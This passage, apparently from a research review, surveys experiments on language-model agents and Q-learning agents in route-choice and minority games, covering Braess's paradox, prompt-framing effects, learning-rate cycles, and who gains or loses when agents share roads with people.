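People learned to take the road that the agents avoided. In groups with 15 agents, they did so 62% of the time in the first few rounds and 95% of the time in the last ten. They did not need to know how many agents were playing. In groups where a quarter of the players were agents, people guessed on average that 63% were.

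This adjustment helped the group as a whole, but very unevenly. If 15 agents always take one road, the best that five people can do for the group is to take the other. The agents' trips then take 80 minutes and the people's take 40, for an average of 70, close to the 71.0 observed. An agent could still cut its trip from 80 to 44 minutes by switching. People who let such agents choose for them would get the longer trips, although the experiment did not test this with real clients.

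### Copies that think alike

Uniform reactions also hurt agents in the minority game. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) mixed Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in groups of 11. Players gained a point for being on the less crowded side and lost one otherwise.

A single agent running Pro, the stronger model, did 0.11 points a round better than the ten Flash-Lite agents. Six Pro agents did 0.33 points a round worse than the five Flash-Lite agents, because six players who choose the same side are a majority of 11. When all 11 were Pro, they lost 0.40 points a round on average, compared with 0.26 when all were Flash-Lite and about 0.25 for players tossing coins.

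This was a small pilot with at most three runs per mix, and the single Pro agent's lead could easily be due to chance. Chong and colleagues also gave every agent a private random number, which it could have used like a coin toss. Few choices followed the number, and the Pro agents did not regain their lead. Chong and colleagues also cite an experiment that rewarded pairs of players for making different choices. Copies of the same language model still made the same choice 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

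In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) studied a similar game in which agents decide whether to go to a bar with limited room. Language-model agents coordinated no better than people or simple decision rules.

### How the prompt describes the past

A language model's only information about earlier rounds is what its prompt contains. Goodyear and colleagues tested how much this matters by having 18 GPT-4o agents play the Braess game that Rapoport and colleagues had used with people. They varied the prompt in three ways. It included either the full conversation so far or a short summary of past rounds, either the agent's payoffs or its regret (how much higher its payoff would have been on the best route in each round), and either everyone's choices or only the agent's own. They tried all eight combinations, four of which appear below.

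| Players | Average number on the link, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Agents: full conversation, payoffs, everyone's choices | 4.7 |
| Agents: summary, payoffs, everyone's choices | 10.9 |
| Agents: full conversation, regret, own choices | 17.5 |
| Agents: summary, regret, own choices | 17.7 |
| Multiplicative weights | 13.9 |
| People | 14.8 |
| Equilibrium | 18 |

The same model can therefore play much closer to equilibrium than people do, or much further from it. Reporting regret to the agents makes this game much easier, because taking the link is always a best reply and so always has zero regret. An agent only has to stay on a route that has never shown any regret. As Braess's paradox implies, getting closer to equilibrium did not make the agents better off.

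Without the link, average loads were close to nine and nine under nearly all the descriptions, but the loads in individual rounds swung widely. With full conversations, the less crowded route had only about 15% of the agents in a typical round. With summaries, it had about 40%, roughly what it would have if each agent chose by coin toss. Goodyear and colleagues suggest, from an informal reading of the responses, that agents with full conversations gave too much weight to the most recent round.

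Prompts can also give agents the inertia that lets traffic settle. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation*, Liu, Yang and Yin (2025) simulated 40 language-model agents choosing between two roads. With f agents on it, the first road takes 20 + 3f minutes and the second takes 40 + f. All 40 agents took the first road on day 1, so each trip took 140 minutes. After six days of adjustment, 15 were on the first road and 25 on the second, and every trip took 65 minutes. That split held for the rest of the 20 days.

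This is a strict equilibrium, but some of its stability came from the researchers prompting the agents to be reluctant to change. In a related simulation, where agents chose when to leave for work, agents without that reluctance overreacted to delays and converged more slowly or not at all.

*Comparing AI and human decision-making mechanisms in daily collaborative experiments* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared people with two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in a 15-player game with an expressway and two local roads. GPT-4 agents' trips cost about 30% more than people's, and GPT-3.5 agents' trips about 37% more. GPT-4 agents changed routes most often, at 1.24 times a day, compared with 0.78 for people and 0.17 for GPT-3.5 agents. Although GPT-3.5 agents changed routes least often, their loads were the furthest from equilibrium. A third kind of program, which learned by trial and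 error, came as close to equilibrium as people did and had slightly lower trip costs.

### Learning by trial and error

Trial-and-error learners can also do better than equilibrium. In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) simulated 100 agents on a version of Braess's network where each trip costs 2 at equilibrium and 1.5 at the optimum.

In Q-learning, an agent keeps an estimate of each route's cost and usually takes the route with the lowest estimate. Here, it tried a random route 1% of the time. After each trip, it moved its estimate for the route it had taken a fraction α of the way towards the actual cost.

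The group often cycled. Many agents left the link at about the same time, which sharply lowered the average cost, and then the cost slowly rose back towards 2. The rise was slow because agents do not update their estimate of a route while they are not using it. When the agents are split between the old routes, the link would cost only about 1, but an agent with an old, high estimate discovers this only by trying the link at random. Agents therefore return to the link a few at a time, and in the meantime everyone's trips cost less than at equilibrium.

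Average costs were lowest when α was between about 0.6 and 0.8, which produced short cycles. When α was 0.01, the group spent long periods near equilibrium. Costs also rose when agents learned about the routes they had not taken, and if they learned about all routes equally quickly, the cycles could disappear. Gisches and Rapoport similarly found that people earned more when they saw only their own route.

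The benefit could be lost if different people design the agents. When everyone else uses an α of 0.6, a single agent does better with about 0.01, because slow learning averages out the fluctuations others cause. When everyone else learns slowly, a fast learner does better. Using information about other routes also benefits each agent, although it hurts the group. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that if designers each look after their own agent, the result would be little or no improvement on equilibrium.

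### Fast and slow learners

Differences in learning speed can also affect who gains from a new road. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, simulated Q-learners on a version of Braess's network with two starting points and 100 agents at each. When both groups learned at the same speed, the total cost settled between the optimal and equilibrium costs, and neither group had a lasting advantage. When one group learned faster, its trips stayed shorter than the other group's after the new road opened, though the total cost was about the same.

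Michailidis and colleagues found that faster learning helped, whereas Carissimo and colleagues found that a slow learner gains when everyone else learns quickly. The results may differ because Michailidis and colleagues changed the learning speed of a whole group instead of one agent, and because their agents gradually stopped trying random routes, so an early lead could become permanent.

They also modelled part of the Amsterdam metro, where the equilibrium is optimal both before and after each extension they studied. When all agents learned at the same speed, total cost eventually reached that optimum. When speeds differed, total cost could remain above the optimum after a hypothetical new line opened, and the group that learned more slowly sometimes kept its longer trips. The researchers use learning speed to represent differences in commuters' money, time and information, but the simulation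 does not test whether richer commuters learn faster.

Self-driving cars could bring such learners onto roads that people also use. Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) simulated this mix with standard learning algorithms in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*. Even in trivial cases, the cars often failed to find an optimal solution or needed long training, and human drivers could end up with longer trips. Training in simulation only partly avoids these problems, because there is no accurate model of how people choose routes. Training on real streets could disrupt traffic, and people would keep changing their routes in response.
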